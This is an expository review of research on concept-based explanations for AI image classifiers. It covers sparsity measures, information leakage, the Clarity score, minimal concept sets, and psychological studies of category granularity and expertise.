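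A system can show a short explanation first and let people open the rest, a technique designers call progressive disclosure. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends it for AI explanations, drawing on earlier research and on experts who complained of information overload. Kulesza and colleagues similarly suggested showing a concrete reason for each song first and the overview of the process on request.

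Readers could save about half their time by starting with a few concepts and opening the rest only when necessary. In the photo study, people typically took 17.4 seconds with 8 concepts and 46.2 seconds with 32. If readers started with 8 and opened the other 24 in one case out of five, and if this added only the difference between the two times, they would average 17.4 + 0.2 × 28.8 ≈ 23 seconds.

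In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) tested staged explanations with 32 people. The explanations described an AI system's training data, including how it was collected and what it was intended for. The study used four versions, combining two levels of detail (summary or detailed) with two ways of presenting it (all at once or in stages).

Detailed explanations increased cognitive load, but people still preferred them and felt that they understood the system better and could trust it more. Staging did not effectively reduce the load, though people felt that they learned more with it. A project page about the study, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, reports instead that staging kept the load of detailed explanations close to that of summaries and that people preferred the summaries. The project page is less reliable, because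 the published abstract and a workshop paper by Anik and Bunt (2026), *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, contradict it on both points.

Staging may have had little room to reduce load, since the average load with detailed explanations was only 3.5 on a seven-point scale. People also read some parts of the detailed explanations and skipped others, so they may already have been limiting their load. A study of 32 people could also easily miss a moderate effect.

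The preference for detail doesn't show that people understood more. Anik and Bunt asked participants to describe the system's strengths and weaknesses, but they consider the accuracy of the answers a weak measure of understanding. They also warn that detail may have raised participants' confidence more than their knowledge. Preferences may also differ in other settings. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews studies in which highly detailed explanations increased trust and others in which they reduced it.

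Staging a list of concepts is also difficult because readers cannot tell from the short list whether the hidden concepts would change the result, so they do not know when to open the full one. If the explanation is a weighted sum, software can show how much the hidden concepts contribute. One photo in the golf course example had a building (−1.94), sky (+1.85), a person (+1.03) and a road (−0.87). A short display could show the building and the sky, followed by "2 other concepts: +0.16 in total". The software could also open the full list automatically whenever the visible concepts alone would select a different class. Readers would then spend extra time mainly on the cases where the short explanation gives the wrong answer.

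## Methods that limit how many concepts people see

Researchers don't have to hide part of a long explanation. They can instead build a model that uses fewer concepts, so that a short list leaves little out, or search a finished model for a small set of concepts that settles its prediction. The main methods reduce different counts:

| Method | What it reduces | What can stay large |
|---|---|---|
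| Penalise the weights between concepts and classes | Concepts with a weight for each class | The vocabulary |
| Switch concepts on or off for each input | Concepts active for one input | The vocabulary and the number of weights per class |
| Search for a smallest set that settles the prediction | Concepts in one explanation | The number of different explanations for one input |
| Remove concepts from all classes at once | The vocabulary in use | The share of remaining concepts with a weight for each class |

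### Penalising weights

A bottleneck model learns its final weights by reducing its errors on training examples. To make most of the weights zero, researchers add a penalty for their size:

training loss = prediction error + λ × [(1 − α)/2 × sum of squared weights + α × sum of absolute weights]

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its squared and absolute parts. The squared part mainly shrinks large weights, because its effect fades as a weight approaches zero. The absolute part shrinks small weights as strongly as large ones. If a concept improves the predictions too little to offset this shrinkage, its weight becomes exactly zero and the concept drops out of the formula for that class.

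Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proposed a standard measure of the result, the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC). It is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = number of non-zero weights / number of classes

The label-free ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues had an NEC of about 35. Srivastava and colleagues reach a chosen NEC by training the final layer at 50 penalty strengths, taking the version closest to the target, and deleting the smallest remaining weights until the NEC matches exactly. Because NEC is an average across classes, some classes still keep more than five concepts at an NEC of 5.

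The VLG-CBM paper suggests limiting the number of effective concepts (NEC) to 5 so that users can easily inspect every concept behind a decision. Its model starts with concepts proposed by a language model and keeps those an object detector can find in the training images. This removes concepts nobody could see, such as "loud music". At an NEC of 5, the model identified 75.8% of birds correctly, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary model without a bottleneck.

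A designer could leave a model as it is and display only its top five concepts. To test how much this would hide, Srivastava and colleagues kept the five largest weights for each bird species and deleted the rest. This changed 49% of the label-free model's decisions, and 81% and 98% of the decisions of two other bottleneck models. It changed only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's decisions, but that was almost inevitable because VLG-CBM already had about five weights per species. Unlike this test, most displays pick the largest contributions for each photo, but they can still hide a lot. In the label-free model's explanation of one bird photo, the top five contributions add up to 7.10 and the others to 4.22.

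Retraining the label-free model to an NEC of 5 removed this remainder, which made the explanation both short and complete. But four of its five concepts were still features that the bird lacked, such as "a brown and white color scheme", so it described little of what the bird looked like.

### Why meaningless concepts can score well

A bottleneck model can be accurate even if its concepts don't mean what their names suggest. It calculates the value of each concept from the list of numbers with which an image model represents a photo. Suppose there are only two such numbers, *p* and *q*, and two "concepts" with arbitrary formulas:

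- "orange legs" = 2*p* + *q*
- "short bill" = *p* − *q*

Adding the two values and dividing by three gives *p*, and subtracting "short bill" from *p* gives *q*. The final layer can therefore recover everything in the original representation, although neither formula is related to legs or bills.

Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the representation has *d* numbers and the bottleneck has *k* concepts with random formulas, the average squared error in reproducing any weighted sum of the original numbers is at most

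*C* × (1 − *k*/*d*) if *k* is less than *d*, and 0 otherwise

where *C* does not depend on *k*. A bottleneck with at least as many concepts as the representation has numbers can thus match the original classifier without any meaningful concepts. Researchers call this problem information leakage: the concept values carry information that the names don't describe. It relies on graded values, since a plain yes or no can carry much less.

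Leakage makes an explanation misleading even to people who read it well. Someone who looks for orange legs in the photo is checking something that does not affect the number in the explanation.

Limiting each class to a few concepts should reduce leakage, because the final layer can no longer combine all the values. The table compares VLG-CBM and the label-free method with a bottleneck of random concepts. The averages are over NEC values of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

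| Accuracy | Birds, NEC 5 | Birds, average | ImageNet, NEC 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 68.9% | 73.4% | 41.5% | 62.0% |
| Label-free | 53.5% | 69.1% | 60.3% | 67.9% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.8% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.0% |

On ImageNet, random concepts did much worse at an NEC of 5, as Srivastava and colleagues expected. But on birds, they lost only a few points and beat the label-free model by 15. The image model in the bird test could already tell the species apart, so even a random mixture of its numbers probably contains much information about the species. When the researchers used CLIP instead, accuracy with random concepts was only 25%. An NEC of 5 therefore does not reliably prevent leakage.

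### Counting contributions instead of weights

NEC also limits the total number of concepts when a model has few classes. A model with three classes and an NEC of 5 can use at most 15 concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) points out that this may be too few for varied classes. For example, ImageNet's pineapple photos include both peeled fruit and plants in a field. A model may need different concepts for the two, although each photo needs only some of them.

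Their alternative, the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), measures how many concepts account for most of a score. For each image and class, the calculation ignores the signs of the contributions and adds them up from the largest down until they reach a chosen share of the total, usually 95%. NCC is the average number of concepts this takes:

NCC = average over images and classes of the smallest *n* for which (sum of the *n* largest contributions) ≥ 0.95 × (sum of all contributions)

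VLG-CBM's explanation of a photo of a bobolink, a North American songbird, shows how this works:

| Concept | Contribution | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Black V on the back | 4.30 | 65% |
| Black and white striped head | 1.94 | 94% |
| Black head and back | 0.27 | 98% |
| Small round body | 0.07 | 99% |
| No white stripes above the eyes | 0.01 | 99.5% |
| All others | 0.03 | 100% |

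The count for this photo and class is three, because two concepts fall just short of 95%. The remaining 5% rarely matters when one class scores far above the others, but it could decide the prediction when two classes have nearly equal scores.

De Santis and colleagues also built a model, M-CBM, whose concepts come from patterns in a trained image model. A language model that can process images then names these patterns. At an NCC of 5, M-CBM was 73.7% accurate on birds, 72.8% on skin lesions and 72.2% on ImageNet, while the original image models reached 76.7%, 79.4% and 76.2%. M-CBM's average accuracy over NCC values from 5 to 30 was only 0.5 to 2.8 points higher than at an NCC of 5, so there was little reason to use many more concepts per prediction on these tasks.

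A short list can also make a mistake easier to find. M-CBM misclassified one skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a form of skin cancer, largely because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

A low NCC doesn't guarantee meaningful concepts. When De Santis and colleagues replaced VLG-CBM's concept names with random words, the model nearly matched its original accuracy on birds, with an NCC of about 1.5. This happened because VLG-CBM labels its training images by looking for a concept only in photos of the classes that the language model linked to that concept. If the labels mark a concept as present only in photos of cardinals, the model learns to detect cardinals, whatever the concept's name.

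When the researchers instead labelled every concept across all the photos, VLG-CBM's accuracy at an NCC of 5 was 69.1%, which casts doubt on how much of its 75.8% at an NEC of 5 came from the named concepts. M-CBM did better with real concepts than with random words at NCC values of 3 to 5, but about equally well with both at 10 or more. So a low count helps limit leakage only if the training labels don't already reveal the class.

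### Switching concepts on or off for each input

A weight penalty produces one formula per class and applies it to every image. Per-input selection adds a switch *z* to each concept, which is 1 if the model may use the concept for this image and 0 if not:

score = *z*₁*w*₁*c*₁ + *z*₂*w*₂*c*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*w*ₙ*c*ₙ

Panousis and Marcos trained a small extra layer that uses CLIP's representation of the image to switch concepts on or off. The layer gives each concept a number between 0 and 1, and the concept is on if its number exceeds a threshold. During training, a penalty discouraged the layer from switching on many concepts. The researchers compared three forms of this penalty, then fixed the switches and retrained the weights.

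On a bird dataset with 312 attributes, their best model used about 11 active concepts per photo and was 77.5% accurate. A simpler method that always kept the 16 concepts with the highest predicted values was only 47.8% accurate, but 68% of its concepts were true of the photo, compared with 54% for the best model. Training for accuracy can favour a concept that separates species well even if the bird in the photo doesn't have it. Panousis and Marcos call the freedom to use such concepts "flexibility" and argue that it reduces interpretability.

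### The Clarity score

They devised Clarity to expose such models. It combines three quantities:

- sparsity = 1 − (active concepts / vocabulary size)
- precision = active concepts that are true of the image / all active concepts
- accuracy = share of images that the model classifies correctly

Sparsity and precision are averages over all images. Clarity is the harmonic mean of the three:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

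A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low, so high accuracy can't make up for false concepts. One of the paper's examples is a photo of chaparral, a dense shrubland, for which human annotators had marked 13 of the dataset's 102 attributes as present. The last row of the table assumes that both models are 60% accurate, to show how the score works.

| | Shorter explanation | Longer explanation |
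|---|---|---|
| Active concepts | 20 | 54 |
| Correct | 10 | 11 |
| Incorrect | 10 | 43 |
| Sparsity | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Clarity at 60% accuracy | 0.61 | 0.34 |

The longer explanation contains one more correct concept and 33 more incorrect ones. This is partly because of its length, but also because its model relied on CLIP's estimates of which attributes fit the photo, while the other model had learned the attributes from human labels.

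Explanations of similar length can also differ greatly in precision, so counting concepts is not enough to compare their quality. On bird photos, the label-free method had about 12 active concepts per photo, 17% of them correct, while the best model with switches had about 11, 54% of them correct. The comparison may be unfair to the label-free method, because Panousis and Marcos replaced its usual large vocabulary with the 312 attributes.

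Clarity is an imperfect guide to readability because its measure of sparsity is relative to vocabulary size. A sparsity of 95% means about 16 active concepts with a vocabulary of 312 attributes, but 750 with a vocabulary of 15,000. A model could therefore score highly even if its lists of concepts are too long to be readable.

### What the Clarity study measured

Panousis and Marcos recruited 50 people for their trust study through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and required no knowledge of birds. The study used 100 random bird photos and eight models, which gave 800 combinations of a photo and a list of concepts.

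The screen showed up to 70 active concepts, each with a number for its contribution. Concepts that supported the model's classification were green and those that opposed it were red. Participants rated the classification from "I'm almost sure it's WRONG" (−2) to "I'm almost sure it's RIGHT" (+2).

| Measure | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Geometric mean of the three parts | 0.97 |
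| Precision | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic mean of the three parts | 0.91 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 |

The correlations for sparsity and accuracy were not statistically significant. When the researchers varied the weights of the three parts, the versions of Clarity that matched trust best gave sparsity the least weight.

The high correlations may largely reflect a single difference between two groups of models. Models that had learned concepts from human labels averaged 0.79 for trust and 0.56 for Clarity, while those that relied on CLIP averaged −0.03 and 0.25. Any measure that separates the two groups this clearly will correlate strongly with trust across eight models, even if it is a poor measure of differences within each group.

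A good explanation should also help people accept a model's correct predictions and doubt its wrong ones. Average ratings for each model can't show whether the explanations did this. People presumably trusted the more accurate models less because those models listed more concepts that didn't fit the bird. Doubting those concepts was reasonable, but it would have been a poor way to judge whether the classification was right.

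### Searching for the smallest set

Canizales and colleagues leave the model unchanged and explain its predictions with minimal sets of concepts, which contain no superfluous ones. They call a set an abductive explanation if it is enough on its own to preserve the prediction, and a contrastive explanation if removing it changes the prediction.

As an invented example, suppose a model predicts "ship" whenever a score reaches 3.5, and a photo contains a harbour (+4), the sea (+3) and a boat (+2).

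- The harbour alone is enough, and so are the sea and the boat together. These are the two abductive explanations.
- Removing the harbour leaves 5 points, so the prediction stays the same. Removing the harbour and the sea leaves 2, and removing the harbour and the boat leaves 3, so these two pairs are the contrastive explanations.

Every contrastive set shares at least one concept with every abductive set, because an abductive set is sufficient for the prediction, and removing other concepts cannot change it. One of the paper's search algorithms uses this relation to find both kinds of set together. Another checks all sets of one or two concepts, and a third tests whether sets found for one image also work for others.

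An exact search would be impossible with 300 concepts, which can form 2³⁰⁰ sets. Checking whether a set is sufficient would also require trying every combination of the remaining concepts. Canizales and colleagues avoid trying these combinations by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original prediction. They can then check each set just once, with all the other concepts erased. Their tests suggest that the assumption usually holds but not always, so a set labeled sufficient may occasionally not be.

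In every group of images they examined, most of the explanations they found had 8 concepts or fewer. They plot this share but don't give an overall percentage. Some explanations were short because one of the search algorithms never looked beyond two concepts. They also write that people in the 32-concept study were most accurate with 8 concepts or fewer, but accuracy in that study was about the same with 8 concepts as with 32.

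A single prediction can also have many short explanations. For photos that one model correctly classified as cars, one combination of methods found an average of about 1,600 contrastive explanations per photo. To reduce this number, the researchers chose explanations that apply to many images, and ten or fewer usually covered a whole group. A reader who sees only one explanation may mistake it for the reason for the prediction, when many others would have served equally well.

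Some of the sets are also hard to understand. "Milk" alone was sufficient for 57% of the cat photos that one model classified correctly, and one of the most common explanations for "ship" in another model combined boat, wreck and sea with sausage. Such explanations may help a developer find faults, but they would probably baffle an ordinary user, however short they are.

Readers could also misunderstand what removing a concept means. Canizales and colleagues erase the concept from the model's internal numbers, not from the photo. When they used an image generator to edit such concepts out of the photos, 96% of the edited photos kept their original classification. The model's internal numbers still indicated the concepts, apparently because the model inferred them from the rest of the scene. A reader told that removing "sea" and "freight" would change the prediction "ship" might reasonably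 expect a photo without them to get a different label, but the label would usually stay the same.

### Letting users choose the compromise

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, let users decide how simple and how faithful an explanation should be. UFO explains a finished model with a weighted sum, and users have three choices:

- **Faithfulness:** whether the explanation should match the model's scores for all classes or only its final prediction. The paper suggests the former for developers and the latter for people who just want to understand a decision.
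- **Number of concepts:** how many concepts the explanation may use in total.
- **Form of the concepts:** whether each one is a yes or no, a probability or an unrestricted number.

UFO starts with all the concepts and gradually increases a penalty on those with the smallest weights across all classes, until only the chosen number remain. It removes a concept from every class, whereas an ordinary weight penalty can remove it from one class and keep it for another.

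In the experiments, simpler explanations were less faithful to the model. For a model that sorted scenes into 16 groups, the average distance between the explanation's scores and the model's was 2.95 with yes-or-no concepts and 1.26 with unrestricted numbers. The main experiments always used 16 concepts, so they measure how much faithfulness is lost by simplifying the values, but not by shortening the list. Some of the gain from unrestricted numbers may also be leakage. The yes-or-no values came from human labels, while the unrestricted numbers came from the model's own representation and could carry information that the concept names don't describe.

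The paper cites the 32-concept study, by the same four researchers, for the view that people can realistically reason with only 16 or 32 concepts, but that study did not establish this limit. UFO's understandability settings are therefore plausible design choices, not measurements of what people understand.

### Does a shorter list help people understand?

All five papers treat fewer concepts as an advantage for readers, but none tested this separately from other differences. Only two collected judgements from people. Panousis and Marcos measured trust, and their shorter explanations often came from models whose concepts were also more accurate.

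Srivastava and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers which of two explanations was more reasonable. Each comparison used 200 images, with three workers per image. On a scale where 3 meant equally reasonable and 5 strongly favoured VLG-CBM, VLG-CBM averaged 3.33 against the label-free model and 3.38 against another method. This modest preference can't be due to the length of the list, because each explanation showed five concepts.

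The other three papers evaluated their explanations with calculations, such as accuracy at a given NCC, the share of images that a set of concepts covers, or the distance between two sets of scores. Canizales and colleagues also had a language model judge which concepts were relevant. These checks are useful for comparing methods, but they don't measure whether people understand five concepts better than fifteen.

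There is still a good case for models that use few concepts, because readers have fewer entries to check and nothing important is missing from the list. The second advantage is probably more secure, since it follows from how the model works and doesn't depend on a limit to what people can handle. But it applies only if the concepts' names are accurate.

Weight penalties would make it fairly easy to test directly how the number of concepts affects understanding. Researchers could train one bottleneck, keep its concepts fixed, and vary the penalty to produce final layers with NECs of 5, 15 and 30. They could then show people every concept that contributes to a decision and ask them to predict the model's output or find its mistakes. If people did no better with 5 concepts than with 15, designers would have little reason to give up accuracy for the shorter list.

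## Coarse and fine concepts

A designer can shorten a list of concepts by choosing broader ones, so a study that changes the length of a list may also change its granularity.

### What a coarser description loses

Suppose a model classifies birds as mallards, tufted ducks, robins or wrens. A fine description includes each bird's distinguishing mark: the mallard's green head, the tuft on the tufted duck's head, the robin's red breast or the wren's upright tail. A coarser description identifies the bird only as a duck or a songbird.

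| Concepts in the explanation | Number | What a reader can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Green head, head tuft, red breast, upright tail | 4 | All four species |
| Duck, songbird | 2 | Ducks from songbirds, but not the species within each group |
| Duck, green head, red breast | 3 | All four species |
| Duck, brightly coloured head or breast | 2 | All four species |

The coarse concept "duck" replaces the fine concepts "mallard" and "tufted duck", but the model classifies these birds separately, so the explanation gives identical reasons for two different predictions.

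Coarse concepts don't always merge classes, though. A "brightly coloured head or breast" covers both the mallard's green head and the robin's red breast. It applies to only one of the two ducks and one of the two songbirds, so this concept and one that separates ducks from songbirds are enough to tell all four species apart.

A set of *n* yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most 2ⁿ classes. Telling 200 bird species apart takes at least eight concepts, because seven allow only 128 combinations. The original bird bottleneck model has 112 concepts.

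In *CoProNN*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) worked with an entomologist to choose three concepts that distinguish five species of wild bee that people often confuse. Three is close to the minimum number of concepts needed to tell five species apart.

| Species | Fuzzy orange | Fuzzy yellow with black stripes | Smooth shiny dark brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Andrena bicolor* | Yes | No | Yes |
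| *Andrena flavipes* | No | No | Yes |
| *Andrena fulva* | Yes | No | No |
| *Bombus lucorum* | No | Yes | No |
| *Bombus pratorum* | Yes | Yes | No |

The concept "fuzzy orange" is fairly coarse. It covers bees that are orange all over, only on the middle of the body, or only near the sting. A finer vocabulary might use a separate concept for each.

With such a short list, missing one concept can lead to the wrong species. If someone overlooks the orange near the sting of *B. pratorum*, the remaining concepts describe *B. lucorum*. Likewise, if they overlook the orange on *A. bicolor*, the remaining concepts describe *A. flavipes*. A longer list of finer concepts could include another clue that reveals the mistake. Chiaburu and colleagues also ran a study with 80 people, but it compared these explanations with showing the model's prediction alone, so it did not test granularity.

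The better level also depends on how often people recognise the concepts. In the four-bird example, suppose that each species is equally common and that readers always recognise a duck or a songbird. With the coarse description, they have to guess between two species and are right half the time. With the fine description, they are right if they notice the bird's mark, and otherwise they guess among four species. If they notice the mark with probability *p*, their accuracy is

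*p* + (1 − *p*)/4

This exceeds 50% whenever *p* is more than one third. If readers notice 60% of the marks, they get 70% of the species right. If the list includes both levels, readers who miss a mark only have to guess between two species, so their accuracy rises to 80%. Fine concepts can therefore be worth showing even if readers often overlook them, and keeping a coarse concept beside them may help.

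### The level people use by default

Psychologists have studied granularity mainly through the names people use for objects. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), Rosch, Mervis and colleagues argued that everyday categories have a basic level, such as "chair", between broader categories like "furniture" and more specific ones like "kitchen chair". Chairs have similar shapes, share many attributes and are used with similar movements. Pieces of furniture have much less in common, and kitchen chairs share most of their attributes with other chairs.

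Rosch and colleagues describe this balance using cue validity, the probability that an object with a given attribute belongs to the category. The sum of the cue validities of a category's attributes should be highest at the basic level.

In this invented example, a collection contains two kitchen chairs, two living-room chairs and four tables. A dash in a cell means that not everything in the category shares the attribute.

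| Attribute | Furniture | Chair | Kitchen chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands indoors | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Has a seat | – | 1 | 0.5 |
| Has a back | – | 1 | 0.5 |
| Has a hard seat | – | – | 1 |
| **Total** | **1** | **2.5** | **2.25** |

"Chair" has the highest total because chairs share more attributes than pieces of furniture do, and because something with a seat or a back is more likely to be a chair than a kitchen chair specifically. But the totals depend on what a person knows. Someone who knew one more attribute unique to kitchen chairs would get 3.25 for "kitchen chair", which would make it the most informative level.

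In one experiment, 45 students heard a name and half a second later saw a photo of an object. They pressed a key to indicate whether the name fitted. Each student heard names at only one level.

| Average response time | Broad name ("furniture") | Basic name ("chair") | Specific name ("kitchen chair") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name fits the photo | 591 ms | 535 ms | 659 ms |
| Name does not fit | 630 ms | 578 ms | 642 ms |

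People were significantly faster with basic names than with either of the other two kinds, and made errors only about 2% of the time. The differences are small in practice. If each of 32 specific concepts took 124 milliseconds longer to check than a basic one, the whole list would take about four seconds longer. People in the photo study by Ramaswamy and colleagues typically spent 46 seconds on a list of that length.

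Granularity might matter more for whether people notice a concept at all. In another experiment by Rosch and colleagues, 80 students said which side of a display a hard-to-see picture had appeared on. They were right 81% of the time when they heard no name first, 69% after a broad name, 90% after a basic name and 88% after a specific one. The drop after broad names was not significant, but basic and specific names clearly helped.

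This suggests that "furniture" would be a poor entry on a checklist, because furniture has no single shape to look for. "Kitchen chair" would be no easier to find than "chair". The evidence is indirect, since people looking for concepts in an ordinary photo have more time but also many objects to search through.

Later experiments suggest that people don't always recognise the basic level first. *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations* reports that people recognise something as an animal faster than as a bird. *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required* (2025) likewise found that 20 people responded to natural scenes faster and more accurately when the categories were broader than the basic level.

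The difference is probably due in part to what people had to tell apart. In the experiment with spoken names, a name that didn't fit always came from a very different category, so students who heard "bird" never had to distinguish a bird from a dog. When a task requires that distinction, recognizing a bird takes more visual detail than recognizing an animal. The easiest level for an explanation may therefore depend on which alternatives the reader has to rule out.

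### Experts use finer categories

*Object Categories and Expertise* (Tanaka and Taylor, 1991) tested whether the basic level depends on knowledge. Each experiment included 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years of experience. Each group also served as novices in the other's field, so a difference between expert and novice results is unlikely to reflect general ability.

When the participants listed the features of animals in their own field, they added almost as many new features for a specific kind, such as "robin", as for "bird" or "dog". Outside their field, they added far fewer for specific kinds. The cue-validity example would predict this pattern for someone who knows more about kitchen chairs.

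The researchers then showed people 86 pictures, about one every two seconds, and asked them to name each object as quickly as possible. Eight of the pictures showed birds or dogs.

| | Specific name ("robin") | Basic name ("bird") |
|---|---|---|
| Bird experts naming birds | 74% | 26% |
| Dog experts naming dogs | 40% | 60% |
| Both groups outside their field | 21% | 76% |

In the remaining 3% of answers outside their fields, people could not identify the animal more specifically when asked later. They knew nearly all the specific names but still tended to say "bird" or "dog". A concept can therefore be familiar without being the first to come to mind.

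Tanaka and Taylor attribute the gap between the two groups of experts to what they practise. Birdwatchers have to identify species quickly, while dog experts often train or breed one or two breeds. In a third experiment, experts confirmed specific categories in their own field as fast as basic ones. *A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking* (2023) describes the same shift towards specific categories in car enthusiasts.

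The lists of features are especially relevant to bottleneck models, whose concepts are often parts with a description, such as "striped chest". Only 14% of the parts that people listed for "bird" or "dog" came with a description, compared with 78% for specific kinds. Bird experts listed an average of 1.25 described parts for each kind of bird, and novices listed 0.58. So even experts listed few such details, although people can often recognise a feature they would not think to list.

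The best level can also vary within one list. Tanaka and Taylor discuss a 1985 experiment by Murphy and Brownell in which people were faster to confirm that a penguin was a penguin than that it was a bird. Penguins look unlike most birds, so "penguin" fits what people see better than "bird" does. A list that mixes the two levels may look inconsistent but be easier to use than one with every concept at the same level.

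These findings may not apply to concepts that don't refer to objects. Tanaka and Taylor note that an earlier study of clinical psychologists found the opposite, with experts' categories overlapping more than novices'. Doctors or managers might not become more precise about concepts such as "time pressure" in the way that birdwatchers do about birds.

### Tests of granularity in AI explanations

Ma's survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports that user studies commonly find a moderate granularity of explanation could help people understand AI. Ma wrote it in May 2022, so it leaves out later work.

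The main support is a 2021 crowdsourcing study by Swati Mishra and Jeffrey Rzeszotarski. According to Ma, people understood a model's predictions better when explanations balanced coarse and fine detail. Here, understanding means how well people could estimate the model's predictions, which is closer to simulation accuracy than to general understanding.

Ma also cites work on house-price charts by Abdul and colleagues, who varied the number of features and the type of chart, not the breadth of concepts. Two other studies cited alongside it are about showing simple information before details. The "common finding" therefore depends mostly on one experiment. Even if its result is sound, "moderate" means somewhere between the coarse and fine versions in that experiment, and a designer with different concepts would still have to find the middle.

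A larger experiment kept the number of concepts fixed but did not control their granularity. Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, compared lists of seven concepts from three sources:

- **People.** Three people looked at the photos and suggested concepts. The researchers gave priority to concepts that all three had mentioned, then to those from two of them.
- **GPT-4.** The language model received the names of the objects in the photos. The researchers asked it for fairly general concepts, similar to those in the middle of a category hierarchy.
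- **ECII.** This logic-based system received the same object names, matched them to Wikipedia's category hierarchy and selected the concepts that best separated the two groups of photos.

Each question showed two groups of eight photos, such as bakeries and apartment buildings. Participants chose which of two lists better represented what the first group had and the second lacked. The experiment used 45 pairs of groups, and the final analysis included 265 people.

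Participants preferred people's lists to ECII's in 83% of comparisons and to GPT-4's in 69%. They preferred GPT-4's lists to ECII's in 63%. Preferences varied considerably across the 45 pairs of groups. GPT-4's lists got more votes than people's for 8 pairs, but fewer than ECII's for 12.

Two of the pairs show how granularity may have contributed:

- **Beauty salons and forest paths.** GPT-4 offered broad concepts such as "furniture" and "home appliances". ECII's list included "hair dryer", "mirror" and "swivel chair", and won by 66 votes to 22.
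- **Bakeries and apartment buildings.** GPT-4 offered "pastry display" and "bread shelf". ECII's list included "bread" and "cake", but also "ceiling", "floor" and "wall", and lost by 72 votes to 12.

In both cases, people preferred the list with more concepts typical of the place. "Furniture" is too broad to suggest a beauty salon, while "floor" is easy to recognise but barely helps to identify a bakery. Concepts probably helped when they separated the two groups well, which is related to granularity but not the same thing.

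Other differences between the lists make it hard to isolate the effect of granularity. GPT-4's list for the beauty salons also included "public transport", which was wrong. Barua and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble producing seven distinct concepts and that a shorter list might have been clearer. If so, fixing the number at seven may have lowered the quality of some lists.

The preference for people's lists is also a weak guide to explaining a classifier. In all three examples Barua and colleagues print, the people's list names the type of place, or something very close to it, such as "bakery" or "salon". This is a good answer to the question participants received, but someone who asks why a model predicted "bakery" learns almost nothing from the concept "bakery", and more from "bread" and "cake". An experiment on preferences could thus favour concepts too close to the label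 to explain the prediction.

### Finer explanations of image models

*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) uses "granular" in a different sense. Its method separates the concepts an image model detects in one photo by finding groups of connected neurons, called circuits. It connects two neurons in neighbouring layers if silencing the earlier one strongly reduces the later one's activity and both respond strongly to many of the same images.

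For a photo of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits, including ones for basic-level concepts such as the sky, flags and a clock. The explanation is fine-grained because it divides the model's response to the photo into many parts, not because each part is a narrow category.

In a study with 33 people, the circuits scored 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the photo, 4.0 for covering its various concepts, and 4.45 for representing what several photos had in common. More than 90% of participants found the connections appropriate, and 70% thought the method captured more meaningful and varied concepts than an older one.

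These scores are opinions about the circuits, and nobody had to use the circuits to predict the model's output. The older method also differs in several other ways, so the comparison can't show that finer detail helped people. Kwon and colleagues suggest that relevance scored lowest because the circuits also cover backgrounds and other secondary features. Their method can produce more circuits by starting from less active neurons, but they warn that the extra circuits may be less relevant to the photo.

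The evidence of usefulness is somewhat better for *CRAFT*, a 2023 method that repeatedly divides concepts into more specific ones. In tests with people, it significantly improved on earlier methods in two of three scenarios, while no method helped in the third. The paper attributes the improvement partly to concepts "at the proper level of granularity". But the tests compared complete methods, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from granularity rather than other improvements.

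No prominent experiment from 2025 or 2026 varied granularity while keeping the number of concepts fixed. Researchers could run one using photos with known model predictions and the same list of concepts written at three levels, such as "vehicle", "car" and "sports car". They would also have to measure the completeness of each version. Otherwise, if people did worse with "vehicle", the researchers could not tell whether it was harder to use or contained too little information.

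### How methods set the level

Many methods rely on a concept hierarchy, which records, for example, that cats are animals and that animals are living things. If annotators have marked every cat in a set of photos, software can use the hierarchy to mark those places as "animal" too. It can't turn "animal" labels into "cat" labels, because the animal might not be a cat. Fine labels are therefore more flexible, though they usually take more work to collect.

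A coarse-to-fine bottleneck model detects broad concepts first and then considers only the finer concepts that belong to them, which is one way to choose concepts for each input. With four broad concepts and seven finer ones under each, someone checking a flat list has to consider all 28 fine concepts. If the model detects only one broad concept, someone following the hierarchy checks 11 concepts in total, the four broad ones and the seven under the one detected.

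The saving depends on getting the broad concept right. If a reader or a model picks the right broad concept 95% of the time, and the right fine concept in 70% of those cases, it succeeds about 67% of the time overall. A mistake in the broad concept is also harder to notice, because the correct fine concept never appears on the list.

Researchers can also choose the level of detail when they describe individual neurons. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let users supply their own concepts at different levels, such as whole objects, parts or colours. An image model marks where each concept appears in a set of photos, so people don't have to label them by hand. The software then searches for a short formula, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", that best matches the places in the photos where the neuron's activation falls within a given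 range.

The measure of this match is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area covered by both the concept and the neuron / area covered by either

The table gives an invented example in which the neuron is active over an area of 100 units.

| Description | Area of the concept | Shared with the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 200 | 90 | 90 / 210 = 0.43 |
| Cat | 80 | 70 | 70 / 110 = 0.64 |
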